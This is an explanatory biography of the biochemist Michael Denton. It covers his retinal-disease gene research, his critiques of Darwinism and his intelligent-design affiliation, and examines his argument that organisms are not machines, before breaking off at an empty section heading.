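# Michael Denton: biochemist, critic of Darwinism and critic of strong AI

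## Who is Michael Denton, and what did he do as a scientist?

Michael John Denton (born 25 August 1943) is a British physician and biochemist. He is best known for *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis*, a 1985 book attacking Darwinian biology, and its 1998 successor, *Nature's Destiny*. He is a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle organisation that promotes intelligent design. As a laboratory scientist, he worked mainly on the genes behind inherited blindness.

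Denton entered the debate about artificial intelligence in 2002, with a chapter written against Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who forecasts machines with human-level minds. Kurzweil was defending strong AI, which in that exchange meant the view that a suitably built machine could have a conscious mind equal to a human's. Denton argued that organisms are not machines, and that human intelligence may therefore be impossible to build. Much of his argument draws on his background in biochemistry, because it rests on claims about cells and the molecules inside them.

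A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells use twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry another molecule or speed up a reaction. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the genes discussed here specify the order of amino acids in a protein. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The cell reads them three at a time, and nearly every triplet stands for one amino acid, so changing a single letter can put the wrong amino acid into the chain.

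Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists consider it the main reason organisms are suited to their surroundings. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of life or the universe. Mainstream biologists reject this claim.

### Training and posts

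Denton completed his medical degree at Bristol in 1969. *Michael Denton*, an episode of the Discovery Institute's podcast ID the Future, describes him as having an MD, as do other short biographies. But in Britain, medical students normally graduate with a bachelor's degree in medicine and surgery (at Bristol, the MB ChB), and the MD is a research doctorate that some doctors take later. Denton was 25 or 26 in 1969, so he most likely took the bachelor's degree, whose American equivalent is the MD.

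Denton then earned a doctorate in biochemistry at King's College London in 1974, with a thesis on developing red blood cells. Bone marrow makes these cells in stages, in which they divide, shrink, fill with haemoglobin and, in mammals, finally expel the nucleus and the genes in it. To study each stage separately, Denton sorted the cells by how fast they sank through a column of liquid. If cells are equally dense, their speed rises with the square of their diameter, so a cell twice as wide sinks four times as fast. After some hours the large immature cells lie well below the small mature ones, and a researcher can draw off and analyse each layer. Denton published with the biochemist H. R. V. Arnstein in the *British Journal of Haematology* in 1973 and, with N. Spencer as a third author, in the *Biochemical Journal* in 1975.

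The years between Denton's doctorate and 1990 are harder to reconstruct. According to an author biography on a bookseller's site, Kidsocado's *Dr. Michael Denton*, he stayed at King's as a postdoctoral fellow during the 1970s and turned to retinal disease in the early 1980s. An unsigned web profile, *Michael denton religion*, adds training in pathology in London and Toronto and lectureships in Sydney and Melbourne, but gives no dates or evidence.

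Better evidence comes from a January 1990 paper by Ott, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *Localizing multiple X chromosome-linked retinitis pigmentosa loci using multilocus homogeneity tests*. Denton is the fourth of its 24 authors. The only Australian institution listed is the Prince of Wales Hospital in Randwick, a suburb of Sydney. It is listed third, after institutions in New York and Newcastle upon Tyne, and the order of the authors' names suggests that it was the affiliation of Denton and J. D. Chen, the co-author listed just before him. So Denton was probably working in Sydney in the late 1980s, which agrees with part of the unsigned profile.

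From 1990 to 2005 Denton was a senior research fellow in the biochemistry department of the University of Otago, in Dunedin, New Zealand. His publications show that his research on eye disease began before he arrived and continued while he was there, although some summaries of his career place it after he left.

### Tracing a disease through families

Most of that research concerned retinitis pigmentosa, a group of inherited diseases in which the light-sensing cells of the retina slowly die. The rods, which work in dim light, usually die first, so patients lose night vision and peripheral vision before central vision. *Exome sequencing identifies a homozygous splice site variant in RP1* (2025) reports that the disease affects one person in 3,000 to 4,000 and that around 130 genes have been implicated worldwide.

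When Denton began, researchers knew very few of these genes, and they searched for them by tracing the disease through families. Paired chromosomes exchange segments before a parent passes them on, so the closer two sites are on a chromosome, the more likely they are to be inherited together. If relatives who have the disease consistently share a marker whose position is known, the disease gene must lie near that marker.

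In 1988 Denton was first author of a study that looked for the disease gene in three large families. In all three, the gene lay on the X chromosome and was most closely linked to a marker called OTC. Another group had found evidence in its families for a location nearer the middle of the chromosome. The 1990 paper pooled data from 62 families to test whether there was one disease gene or two. Ott and colleagues found the observed pattern of inheritance 6.4 billion times more probable if there were two. They estimated that one lay very close to OTC and accounted for 60 to 75 per cent of the families.

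Studying recessive diseases requires a different kind of family. A person develops a recessive disease only if both copies of the gene, one from each parent, are faulty. Carriers of a single faulty copy are healthy, so a rare fault can pass unnoticed for generations. The disease is more likely when the parents are related, because both may have inherited the same faulty copy from a shared ancestor.

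Suppose one in a thousand copies of a gene is faulty. A child of unrelated parents then has a one in a million chance of inheriting two faulty copies. If the parents are first cousins, there is also a one in sixteen chance that the child's two copies descend from the same ancestral copy, which raises the risk to about one in 16,000, some sixty times higher.

Such families also make the gene easier to find. An affected child has inherited the same ancestral stretch of DNA twice, so the two copies match at the faulty gene and for some distance on either side. Researchers look for stretches where every affected sibling has matching copies and the healthy siblings do not. According to Kidsocado, Denton spent several months a year for nearly two decades living and working in India and Pakistan, where large families of this kind are relatively common.

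### One wrong amino acid

The clearest example of this method's results is *Mutation of the gene encoding cellular retinaldehyde-binding protein*, a short paper that Maw, Kennedy and colleagues published in October 1997. The first author, Marion Maw, worked in the Otago biochemistry department. Denton is the last of the ten authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in biomedical papers.

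Too little vitamin A in the blood impairs the retina, so Maw and colleagues considered any gene that helps the retina handle vitamin A a candidate for causing inherited blindness. One such gene, RLBP1, encodes a carrier protein called CRALBP. In a family whose parents were related, the team found that each affected sibling had two copies of the same altered version of RLBP1, both inherited from one ancestor.

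The alteration, called G4763A, replaces a single letter, G, with an A at position 4763 in the gene's sequence. The triplet containing that letter normally codes for the amino acid arginine but now codes for glutamine, so the cell builds the protein with glutamine at position 150. Arginine carries a positive electrical charge and glutamine carries none, so the swap could plausibly affect the protein's shape and what it can hold.

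The swap was plausible, but that was weak evidence that it caused the disease, because every family carries harmless variants, and one of them can easily sit close to the real cause and be inherited with it. So the team tested the protein itself. They put the normal and the altered gene into bacteria, which made both versions of CRALBP. The altered version dissolved less well. The researchers purified the part that did dissolve, confirmed its structure by mass spectrometry (which identifies molecules by their mass), and found that it could not bind 11-cis-retinaldehyde, the form of vitamin A that CRALBP normally carries. Because they tested only dissolved protein, clumping alone cannot explain the failure.

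This can cause blindness because vision depends on recycling a molecule made from vitamin A. Each light-sensing cell holds bent molecules called 11-cis-retinaldehyde. When light strikes one, it straightens into a form called all-trans, which starts the signal that leads to vision. The straightened molecule cannot respond to light again until a series of enzymes restores the bend. *Effects of deficiency in the RLBP1-encoded visual cycle protein CRALBP* describes this process, called the visual cycle, and CRALBP's role in it as a carrier. Much of the cycle takes place outside the light-sensing cells, in a layer behind them called the retinal pigment epithelium and in supporting cells called Müller cells. Both of these make CRALBP.

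Without a working carrier, the retina renews its supply of bent molecules too slowly. Patients first notice that their eyes take a very long time to adjust to the dark. Later they lose peripheral vision, and the centre of the retina wastes away. The carrier also seems to protect against loose retinaldehyde, which is reactive and toxic. According to *Intracellular Retinoid-Binding Proteins (CRBP, CRALBP, CRABP) as Emerging Drug Targets*, a review from August 2026, CRALBP limits the damage.

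In 1997 the last step of this chain was still an inference. Maw and colleagues had studied one family and tested one protein in a test tube, and they wrote that the missing function "presumably" disrupted the retina's handling of vitamin A. *Interim safety and efficacy of gene therapy for RLBP1-associated retinal dystrophy* provided much stronger evidence in 2024. Doctors used a modified virus to deliver a working copy of RLBP1 beneath the retinas of 12 patients whose own two copies were faulty. The patients' eyes adapted to the dark significantly faster at every dose, and retinal deposits left by the disease cleared. The trial was small and open-label, and some patients had inflammation or local damage to the pigment layer. Even so, the recovery is hard to explain unless the faulty gene caused the disease.

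### Shared discoveries

Denton's other gene work involved more researchers. Mutations in RP1, a gene on chromosome 8, cause a mostly dominant form of retinitis pigmentosa, in which one faulty copy is enough. Other researchers had already narrowed the search to one region of the chromosome by studying a large family in Kentucky. In *Mutations in a novel retina-specific gene cause autosomal dominant retinitis pigmentosa* (1999), Sullivan, Heckenlively and colleagues identified the gene and two mutations in it. Denton is seventh of the paper's ten authors. A later review, *Retinitis Pigmentosa*, explains that the RP1 protein helps light-sensing cells align and stack the discs in which they catch light.

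Kidsocado also credits his research with finding the gene that doctors at Moorfields, a London eye hospital, gave to patients in their first successful trial of gene therapy. That gene is RPE65, and Denton was one of many researchers who contributed to an important result about it. Biologists already knew of the gene and its protein. Gu, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Mutations in RPE65 cause autosomal recessive childhood-onset severe retinal dystrophy*, screened about 100 patients and found five mutations that probably caused their disease. Denton is the tenth of the paper's eleven authors. A second team, Marlhens, Bareil and Griffoin (1997), reported the same link in *Mutations in RPE65 cause Leber's congenital amaurosis*, published in the same issue of *Nature Genetics*.

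### The method and its reach

All of these studies explain a disease by analysing the organism part by part until they find one gene or protein whose failure accounts for the symptoms. With RLBP1, this method worked about as well as it ever does. The 2024 trial resembled a repair, as anyone who thinks of organisms as machines would expect, because doctors supplied the missing part and some of the lost function came back.

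The same research also shows the limits of such explanations. Patients of the same age with an identical RP1 mutation can differ considerably in how much sight they have left, and *Retinitis Pigmentosa* suggests that other genes are largely responsible. A larger limit is that knowing which broken protein stops a retina from working does not explain how a retina gets its form. Denton later focused on this second question. According to Kidsocado, he returned to retinal cells and red blood cells, the two kinds he had studied longest, to ask how far genes determine a cell's shape, and he came to believe that some properties of a living whole cannot be inferred from its parts in isolation. The RLBP1 and RP1 papers neither support nor contradict that view.

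Denton trained in medicine, biochemistry and human genetics, and has published journal articles in those fields as well as in theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology. None of his degrees or research posts were in computer science. He has worked on proteins and cells for decades, but he has no comparable expertise in what a computer can or cannot be made to do.

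## What did he argue about evolution, and how did he come to the Discovery Institute?

In *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985), Denton accepted that organisms change in small ways and that new species form. But he argued that this process could not have produced the major groups, such as reptiles and mammals, and he doubted that those groups shared ancestors at all.

In 1985, Denton attacked both common descent and natural selection. By 1998 he had accepted common descent but still doubted natural selection. Much of the confusion about his views comes from treating these as a single claim, when someone can accept that whales descend from land mammals and still doubt that natural selection produced the change.

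Denton revived typology, a view most biologists held in the early nineteenth century, as an alternative to shared ancestry. Typologists think each major group has a fixed plan and that its members vary only within it. Mark Vuletic (1996), in *Review of Michael Denton's Evolution*, quotes him calling common descent "a highly speculative hypothesis entirely without direct factual support".

### Fossils, limbs and new proteins

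Denton argued that the fossil record lacks the transitional forms evolution requires. He discounted the usual candidates because they were not intermediate in every feature and fossils rarely preserve soft organs such as lungs. The geologist Keith Miller, in *Review of "Evolution"*, accused him of seriously misrepresenting the fossil evidence. Denton's standard was also too strict, because different parts of an animal can evolve at different speeds. Since 1985, palaeontologists have found feathered dinosaurs, early whales with hind legs, and *Tiktaalik*, a fish with the beginnings of a wrist.

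He also questioned homology, the underlying likeness between structures such as a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. Biologists explain the shared bones by a shared ancestor. Denton argued that inherited structures should come from the same genes and the same steps in the embryo, and often they do not. Vertebrate embryos, for example, differ markedly in how their cells move to form the first layers of the body. Vuletic answered that yolk causes much of the difference. A bird's embryo develops on top of an enormous yolk that obstructs its cells, yet mammal embryos, which have no such obstacle, make similar movements. Geneticists have since found that related genes, the Hox genes, help lay out the limbs of all these animals. Denton was right that similar structures can develop in different ways, but development itself can evolve, so these differences are not evidence against a shared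 ancestor.

Denton's argument about new proteins was closer to his own field. A chain of 100 amino acids can have 20<sup>100</sup> different sequences, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, and only a small fraction of them do anything useful. Denton held that most working proteins are too isolated for evolution to get from one to another by single changes. He compared them to sentences, in which turning "sat" into "stood" one letter at a time produces nonsense such as "stt" and "stoo". If proteins are like that, selection removes the failed intermediates, and a new protein can arise only if several changes happen together by chance.

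Suppose a new function needs ten particular changes, each of which occurs once in a million births. All ten would occur together about once in 10<sup>60</sup> births. But if each change is useful by itself, it can spread before the next one arrives, and all ten should appear within about ten million births, plus the time each needs to spread. The odds therefore depend on whether working intermediates exist.

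Denton gave little direct evidence that they do not. Vuletic objected that language tolerates small changes much less well than organisms do, since a cow with slightly shorter hind legs still functions. Denton also quoted the biologist Emile Zuckerkandl on how hard it is to convert one protein into another. According to Vuletic, Zuckerkandl largely contradicts Denton in that article, arguing that most advanced proteins cannot change directly into one another but that each could have evolved gradually from a common ancestor.

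### The cytochrome c example

Denton based his best-known argument on cytochrome c, a protein of roughly 100 amino acids that helps cells extract energy from food. Because so many organisms have it, biochemists can line up the versions from two species and count the positions where the amino acids differ.

A bacterium's cytochrome c differs by 64 to 69 per cent from those of yeast, wheat, a moth, a tuna, a pigeon and a horse. Denton called this pattern "molecular equidistance". He expected that if life had advanced from bacteria through simpler organisms to mammals, yeast's protein would be closer to the bacterium's than a horse's is. He found the same pattern among vertebrates. A carp's cytochrome c differs by 13 to 14 per cent from those of a frog, a turtle, a chicken, a rabbit and a horse, although textbooks place amphibians and reptiles between fish and mammals. Denton concluded that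 each group was isolated, with no intermediates between them.

The geneticist Philip Spieth, reviewing *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* in 1987, replied that Denton had confused cousins with ancestors. Today's bacteria and horses descend from a common ancestor, and both lineages have been changing since they separated.

Suppose, for illustration, that the bacterium's lineage split from the one leading to yeast and horses two billion years ago. The bacterium's protein and the horse's have each had two billion years to change, which makes four billion years of change between them. The total is the same for the bacterium and yeast, even though yeast may look simpler than a horse, because their lineages split at the same time. If the protein changes at a similar rate in every lineage, the bacterium's version should differ about equally from the horse's and the yeast's, just as two sisters are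 equally related to a first cousin.

Common descent predicts a graded series only when the comparison starts inside the group. Spieth found such a series in Denton's own table, where the horse's protein is most like the turtle's, then the fish's, then the insect's, and least like the bacterium's. A horse protein that resembled wheat's more than a turtle's would have been a problem for common descent. Biologists had already predicted and observed equidistance by 1963. The French biologist Guillaume Lecointre (1997), in *Evolution et molécules*, devoted a book chapter to rebutting Denton's treatment of protein sequences.

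Denton knew of the cousin explanation and had a better objection to it. Yeast can reproduce within hours and horses take years, so he saw no reason for their proteins to change at the same rate. Vuletic quotes a reply that the number of generations does not matter, because mutations also build up in the reproductive cells of long-lived animals. That is an overstatement, since DNA changes faster per year in mice than in apes, but the explanation needs only roughly equal rates. Also, when two proteins differ at as many as 65 per cent of positions, many positions have changed more than once, and a second change at the same position usually does not add to the number of differences. Large percentages therefore end up close together even when the rates differ somewhat.

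Typology does not explain the equal distances, because there is no reason to expect separate types to be equally far apart. Vuletic adds that introns, stretches of genetic sequence that the cell cuts out before making a protein, show the same pattern of relatedness. Shared ancestry can explain this pattern, which is hard to attribute to similar ways of life.

Spieth thought the book could not have passed "the most sympathetic peer review", and other biologists were equally harsh. But it had some admirers. Woodward (1988), in *First PSCF Review*, quotes Murray Eden, an emeritus professor at MIT, who told Denton he had demolished the "simplistic view of evolution" taught in elementary courses. This is a much weaker claim than saying he had demolished the theory itself. The Dutch reviewer Gert Korthof, on his website Was Darwin Wrong?, found errors and bias in the book but still thought nobody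 could fully understand modern Darwinism without reading it.

### From gaps to natural law

In 1998 Denton reversed his position on common descent. In *Nature's Destiny*, he described his argument as "entirely consistent with the basic naturalistic assumption of modern science", by which he meant that natural processes ultimately explain everything, including the origin of humans. He called this assumption "entirely opposed" to special creation, the belief that God made living things by suspending natural law. He wrote that organisms are "no less natural than salt crystals, atoms, waterfalls, or galaxies".

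Korthof (1998), in *From the impossibility of evolution to the inevitability of evolution*, traces the change to a passage about DNA. Denton was struck that the genomes of all organisms lie close together among the vast number of possible sequences, and that small natural steps could connect them. Human and chimpanzee genomes, for instance, differ by about 1 per cent. He also reasoned that DNA can change harmlessly while the cell is not using it to make protein, so a lineage could reach a new structure without passing through a series of useless organs. This removes the obstacle he had illustrated with sentences.

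Korthof complains that Denton never said what had been wrong with his earlier chapters on fossils, homology and protein sequences. Among Denton's defenders, Timaeus, in the pseudonymous 2008 post *Rejoinder from Timaeus 4B*, maintains that Denton still thought Darwinism failed and stood by many of the arguments in his 1985 book. Casey Luskin, in *Biologist Michael Denton Revisits His Argument*, treats reports that Denton had abandoned the book's case as rumours. They are right that Denton kept his case against natural selection, but he did give up the book's case against common descent.

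He now argued that the laws of nature are uniquely suited to life, and especially to creatures like us. The idea came from *The Fitness of the Environment* (1913) by Lawrence Henderson, a Harvard biochemist. Henderson had noticed, for example, that carbon dioxide, the waste product of burning food with oxygen, is a gas, so animals can breathe it out. Denton told ID the Future that a friend in Paris introduced him to the book and that he read all of it on a flight back to Australia.

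Denton extended the argument to light, metals, DNA, proteins and the cell, but water is his best case. Ice floats, so lakes and oceans freeze from the top and stay liquid beneath. Water also takes a lot of heat to warm up and carries a lot away when it evaporates, which helps warm-blooded animals keep a steady temperature. He conceded on the podcast that the heat needed to warm water is a disadvantage for bumblebees, which have to warm their muscles before they can fly, but he took this as a sign that water suits animals like us in particular. Anyone who counts the benefits to humans and sets aside the costs to bees will conclude that the universe was made for humans, whatever the facts are.

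His argument about sunlight is weaker. About 70 per cent of the sun's radiation falls between 0.3 and 1.5 microns, a narrow band that life can use and that air and water let through. Marie George (2001), reviewing *Nature's Destiny* in *The Thomist*, quotes him comparing this to drawing the same card four times from a deck of 10<sup>25</sup>. The comparison wrongly assumes that every part of the spectrum is equally likely and that the draws are independent. Korthof notes that Denton himself explained the band by the temperature of the sun's surface, about 6,000°C. Korthof also objects more broadly that Denton has adaptation backwards, because selection fits varying organisms to their surroundings, while atoms neither vary nor undergo selection.

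Denton argued that his critics had to show that some alternative chemistry works better. Korthof describes an eight-letter form of DNA, built by chemists in 2019, that keeps its double helix and can be copied into RNA with a modified enzyme. It shows that DNA can work with more than the four natural letters, but not that a cell would do better with eight.

George quotes Denton as saying elsewhere that if the genomes of higher organisms contained vast quantities of junk, "the whole argument of this book would collapse". Many geneticists think that most human DNA has no function that selection preserves, so the argument may well have failed by his own standard. George, who admired the book, did not see why harmless leftover DNA should ruin the argument. She is probably right, because Denton did not need to make it depend so heavily on perfection.

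He was more cautious about claiming that natural law also directs evolution, and admitted that the evidence for this was much weaker. He reasoned that the parts of an organism depend on one another so closely that one cannot change much unless others change with it, and that something must coordinate the changes. He pointed to the lungs of birds and to the lobster's eye, which focuses light with square mirrors instead of lenses. In Times Higher Education's *Awe, wonder and gene committees* (1999), the Cambridge palaeobiologist Simon Conway Morris found the book's argument about water persuasive and thought Denton deserved a sympathetic hearing. But he saw no mystery in the lobster's eye, since the growing larva shows the transition from an ordinary compound eye.

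Korthof could not see how natural law would direct evolution. DNA can store information because any of its four letters can follow any other, so its chemistry does not favour the sequences that lead to humans. Denton also put the chance of *Homo sapiens* arising on an Earth-like planet at one in a million, which is odd if natural law directs evolution towards humans.

Denton wrote in the preface that Darwinists and creationists make the same mistake, because both treat life as something that need not have existed. Creationists see organisms as God's artefacts, and Darwinists see them as products of chance and selection. This remark matters for his later argument about AI. Both doctrines took shape in the early nineteenth century, when many people compared organisms to machines. Denton was already suspicious of the comparison, although in the same preface he used the example of taking apart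 a watch to explain his method and wrote of "the machinery of the cell".

### Fire and technology

Denton has since expanded parts of *Nature's Destiny* into a series of shorter books: *Fire-Maker* (2016), *The Wonder of Water* (2017), *Children of Light* (2018), *The Miracle of the Cell* (2020) and *The Miracle of Man* (2022). Their main argument about technology starts with fire. Wood burns steadily only if the air contains enough oxygen, and far more oxygen would set off fires everywhere. A fire-maker must also live on land, have hands, and be large enough to tend a flame, which rules out even an intelligent dolphin. With fire, it is possible to smelt metals and then make scientific instruments. If this is right, it limits what kind of creature can begin to build machines, but not what the machines can eventually do.

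### The Discovery Institute

Denton's 1985 book came out before the intelligent design movement existed. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Aguillard* that states could not require public schools to teach creationism alongside evolution. Intelligent design then emerged as a less openly religious alternative, according to NCSE's *[Review] Designer Science*, published in October 2026 by the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution.

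Several founders of the movement had read Denton. Phillip Johnson, the law professor who led it, and Michael Behe, a biochemist, both say that his book turned them against the standard account of evolution. Miller writes that Johnson's *Darwin on Trial* (1991) draws extensively on it. Behe later dedicated a book partly to Denton. Denton also influenced George Gilder, who co-founded the Discovery Institute. Johnson and Behe seem to have reacted differently when Denton accepted common descent and naturalism. Korthof noticed that the back cover of *Nature's Destiny* carried praise from Behe but not from Johnson, who campaigned against naturalism itself.

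It is unclear when Denton became a fellow of the Institute, or whether he has been one continuously. The Institute published his exchange with Kurzweil in 2002. He was a senior fellow by 2012, when Luskin introduced him by that title on the podcast ID the Future after he had spoken at the Institute's annual conference. The podcast's notes still used the title when the interview was repeated in April 2026. The Institute's press has published his fine-tuning books and *Evolution: Still a Theory in Crisis* (2016), in which he returned to his critique of Darwinism.

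Denton is an unusual member of the Institute. ISCAST's *Book Reviews—Evolution* notes that he describes himself as an agnostic and looks only for natural explanations. He also rejects biblical creationism. The philosopher Barbara Forrest, a critic of the Institute, quotes its aim of replacing materialism with a "theistic understanding" in which God created nature and humanity, an aim that an agnostic naturalist can hardly share.

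But he and the Institute agree that Darwinism fails and that nature shows purpose. He is also useful to the Institute because critics cannot dismiss him as a biblical literalist. Paul Nelson (2002), in *Life in the Big Tent*, recalls that most active opponents of Darwinism had once been young-earth creationists, whom critics could dismiss that way. Nelson, a fellow of the Institute, reported in *A New Deal for Intelligent Design?*, an online discussion with Coe and George, that Denton had once described his view of biology as "pure Aristotle". Aristotle thought that living things have purposes of their own, and Nelson considered this view enough to make Denton a "design theorist", though he doubted that Denton's idea of purpose works.

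Intelligent design has no standing as a scientific theory. The reviewer for NCSE describes scientists as "uniformly opposed" to its arguments. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that it is not science and that a public school district could not promote it in biology classes. Denton's version avoids miracles and accepts the history of life that biologists have worked out. But he has not shown that natural law steers evolution, and his claim that the laws of nature exist for the sake of life is a philosophical interpretation that biologists have not needed.

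## Why does he think organisms are not machines?

Denton thinks that physical law fixes the basic forms of life, whereas engineers can give a machine almost any form they like. He also thinks that the parts of a living thing, unlike those of a machine, depend on the whole for their shape. He developed both ideas for proteins and then applied them to cells and whole bodies.

Biologists had argued over such ideas for two centuries, and four of their positions are relevant to Denton's. Mechanists hold that an organism, like a machine, can be explained by its parts and their arrangement. Vitalists hold that living things have something lifeless matter lacks, which in strong vitalism is an immaterial agency that directs them. Organicists reject any such agency, but they think an organism as a whole has natural properties that its parts in isolation cannot explain. Structuralists think that physical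 law, more than natural selection, determines the basic forms of life. Denton is both a structuralist and an organicist, and the two views are not always compatible.

### Proteins as crystals

Denton and Craig Marshall, a colleague at Otago, outlined the idea in *Nature* in 2001. *The Protein Folds as Platonic Forms* (Denton, Marshall and Legge, 2002) gave the full argument in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. A fold here is the shape of a basic unit of 80 to 200 amino acids.

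If each link in a chain of 150 amino acids can take only three positions, the chain has 3<sup>150</sup> possible arrangements. The paper gives this as 10<sup>68</sup>, but the correct figure is about 3.7 × 10<sup>71</sup>. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the number being enormous. Estimates of the number of protein folds ranged from about 1,000 to 4,000.

The number of folds is so small because a protein chain settles where its free energy is lowest, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Parts of the chain coil into helices or lie side by side in sheets, and these can pack together in only a few ways. Denton and his co-authors compare these packing rules to the rules that generate the 92 natural elements. They infer that physics determines the folds as it determines the forms of crystals, and that the same folds will appear wherever life uses the same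 20 amino acids. In their view, selection only adapts the folds. Enzymes with completely unrelated jobs, for example, share one fold called the TIM barrel.

They call the folds Platonic because Plato thought physical things imitate timeless forms. The Victorian anatomist Richard Owen had applied a similar idea to skeletons, and thought animals on other planets might share the vertebrate plan.

However, the estimate of 4,000 counts the arrangements that physics allows, while the estimate of 1,000 counts the folds that life uses, because it is based on the rate at which researchers were finding new ones. If both are right, life uses about a quarter of the possible folds, and which ones it uses may be a result of history.

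Denton and colleagues also point out that some proteins share a fold although their sequences show no trace of common ancestry. They take this as a sign that the same fold evolved several times. But related proteins can also keep the same fold after their sequences have diverged so far that no likeness remains. There is good evidence that physics restricts the folds, but much weaker evidence that selection contributed little.

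To explain how folds first arose, Denton had to reverse his 1985 argument that working proteins are isolated from one another. He and his co-authors cited a suggestion that one random chain in a hundred may fold into a stable shape, and evidence that one sequence can sometimes take either of two folds. They concluded that a few thousand random chains would yield every fold life uses.

That is too few, because at a rate of one in a hundred, a thousand different folds would require at least 100,000 chains, and about 750,000 if all the folds were equally common. A millionth of a gram of protein contains trillions of chains, so the conclusion could still be right. But it depends on that rate, and the experiments they cite for it recovered proteins made of helices, so other folds may be far rarer. Many advocates of intelligent design argue the opposite, that folds are too rare for unguided evolution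 to find.

### A part that needs the whole

The best evidence for Denton's claim about parts and wholes comes from ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen studied its first 20 amino acids separately. They had no fixed shape on their own, but most of them formed a helix when they combined with the rest of the enzyme. Fragments of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, also lost most of their structure once separated, whereas a Lego brick has the same shape whether or not it is part of a model.

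Denton and colleagues connect this with a passage in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant thought that the parts of an organism produce one another and exist for the sake of the whole. The parts of a watch also serve the whole, but "one wheel in the watch does not produce the other". A watch cannot repair itself either, whereas a protein fold can, in a limited way. Collisions inside the cell constantly push the fold out of its proper shape, and it returns to it by any of countless routes because that shape has the lowest energy.

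Kant's description fits a protein fold only loosely, because the parts of the fold shape one another but the cell makes them, building the chain one amino acid at a time. It fits a whole cell much better, since a cell makes and replaces its own parts.

Few mechanists think that each part of a protein has its shape independently of the others, which is the view the ribonuclease result refutes. Most include the interactions between parts in their explanation, and in ribonuclease these are ordinary chemical forces. Anfinsen concluded that the complete sequence determines the shape, because the unfolded enzyme can refold by itself in a test tube. Denton and his co-authors prefer to say that physics determines the possible shapes and the sequence leads the chain to one of them. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish between these descriptions. They also cited the difficulty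 of predicting a fold from its sequence, but computer predictions have since improved greatly.

The crystal analogy helps the mechanist, because a crystal is explained by its constituents and the forces between them. A mechanist can also agree when the 2002 paper traces organic forms to "the intrinsic natural properties of their constituents". Denton's structuralism is therefore more an argument against selection than against mechanism, and only his organicism directly challenges the view that organisms are machines.

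### Where he accepts the machine picture

Denton and colleagues limit their claim to single folds. Most working proteins contain two or more, and the paper describes these combinations as "Lego-like" assemblies that selection put together as genes duplicated and fused.

In *Physical law not natural selection as the major determinant of biological complexity* (2003), Denton, Dearden and Sowerby also concede that the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that bacteria swim with, is a contingent arrangement of matter, meaning that physics did not require it. They call the assembly of such structures "a strikingly mechanical affair". Behe had made the flagellum a leading example of a molecular machine that needed a designer.

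In the 2002 paper, Denton and his co-authors repeat his complaint that Darwinists and creationists both use the metaphor of organisms as machines. They trace the metaphor to the watch that the theologian William Paley used to argue for a designer. If organisms are not like watches, Paley's argument loses its premise, and so do its modern versions based on molecular machines.

The 2003 paper adds an argument from size. People can arrange matter into watches or jumbo jets almost at will, but inside a cell, heat keeps molecules in constant motion and chemical forces dominate. Parts are hard to put in place and keep there, so cells rely heavily on structures that assemble themselves. In one experiment, researchers mixed microtubules, which are stiff protein tubes, with kinesin, a protein that moves along them. The mixture formed patterns that no gene directly specified. The patterns varied with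 the concentration of kinesin, and one was star-shaped, like those that help separate chromosomes when a cell divides.

This is a good reason to doubt that cells are built like watches. But Denton and colleagues also note that nanotechnologists prefer self-assembly for the same reason. Since people can use self-assembly too, it does not by itself distinguish organisms from the things people make.

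### From proteins to cells and bodies

In the 2002 paper, Denton and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that physical law may fix the forms of whole cells. *Stentor*, a large single-celled organism, regains its shape after a researcher cuts and rearranges it. *Tetrahymena*, another single-celled organism, has kept its form for perhaps a billion years while its molecules have changed greatly. They think such cells may be settling into a preferred state, as a protein does when it folds. But a protein can fold in about a second, while *Stentor* can take 40 hours to recover. A cell can also use its genes and a constant supply of energy to direct repairs, so its recovery does not show that physics alone fixes its shape.

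Denton made his fullest organicist case in *Cells as irreducible wholes*, a paper he wrote with two co-authors that appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2013. They argue that after six decades of molecular biology, nobody has reproduced the unique properties of living cells in a mechanical system or explained them from the parts. They conclude cautiously that organicism might revive in this century. The evidence supports nothing stronger, because a property that biologists have not yet explained may be irreducible or may just be hard to explain.

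Denton extended structuralism to whole bodies in *The Types* (2013), a paper in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal sympathetic to intelligent design. He expanded the case in *Evolution: Still a Theory in Crisis* (2016). He argues that natural selection has never explained the basic plans of the major groups, such as the five-digit pattern of the vertebrate limb. These plans often seem to serve no particular function, and many have lasted for hundreds of millions of years in animals with very different ways of life. Unlike in 1985, he accepts that these groups share ancestors, and he thinks natural law determined their plans.

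In *The Types*, an article summarising part of the book, Denton (2016) credits biologists before Darwin with discovering that living things fall into ever more inclusive classes. He is right, but branching descent produces exactly this pattern, so the pattern gives no extra support to laws of form.

The stability of body plans is better evidence, but it too has another explanation. Once many later steps in an embryo's development depend on an early one, a change to the early step disrupts them all, and selection usually removes the change. A body plan can therefore become fixed by accident and stay fixed. Some of the earliest four-limbed animals had seven or eight digits, which suggests that the limb's form is partly accidental. Denton could cite packing rules, energy minima and an estimate of the total number of folds when he argued about proteins, but he has nothing comparable for body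 plans.

### Is he a vitalist?

Denton does not accept an immaterial life force in any of these works. The 2002 paper discusses the view of Hans Driesch, a German embryologist and the best-known vitalist of the twentieth century, that life has its own laws. Denton and his colleagues call this "a very weak form of the doctrine" if it means only that living forms have special laws, as crystals do. They consider this form compatible with materialism, and their argument requires no stronger vitalism.

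*Cells as irreducible wholes* uses "vitalism" only for the strong doctrine that an immaterial agency directs life, and sides with the organicists, who replaced that agency with the natural activity of the whole organism. *The Types* and the 2016 book return to special laws of biological form, which is in effect the weak vitalism of 2002. The 2003 paper assumes even less, since it appeals to ordinary physical law.

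### Moran and Myers

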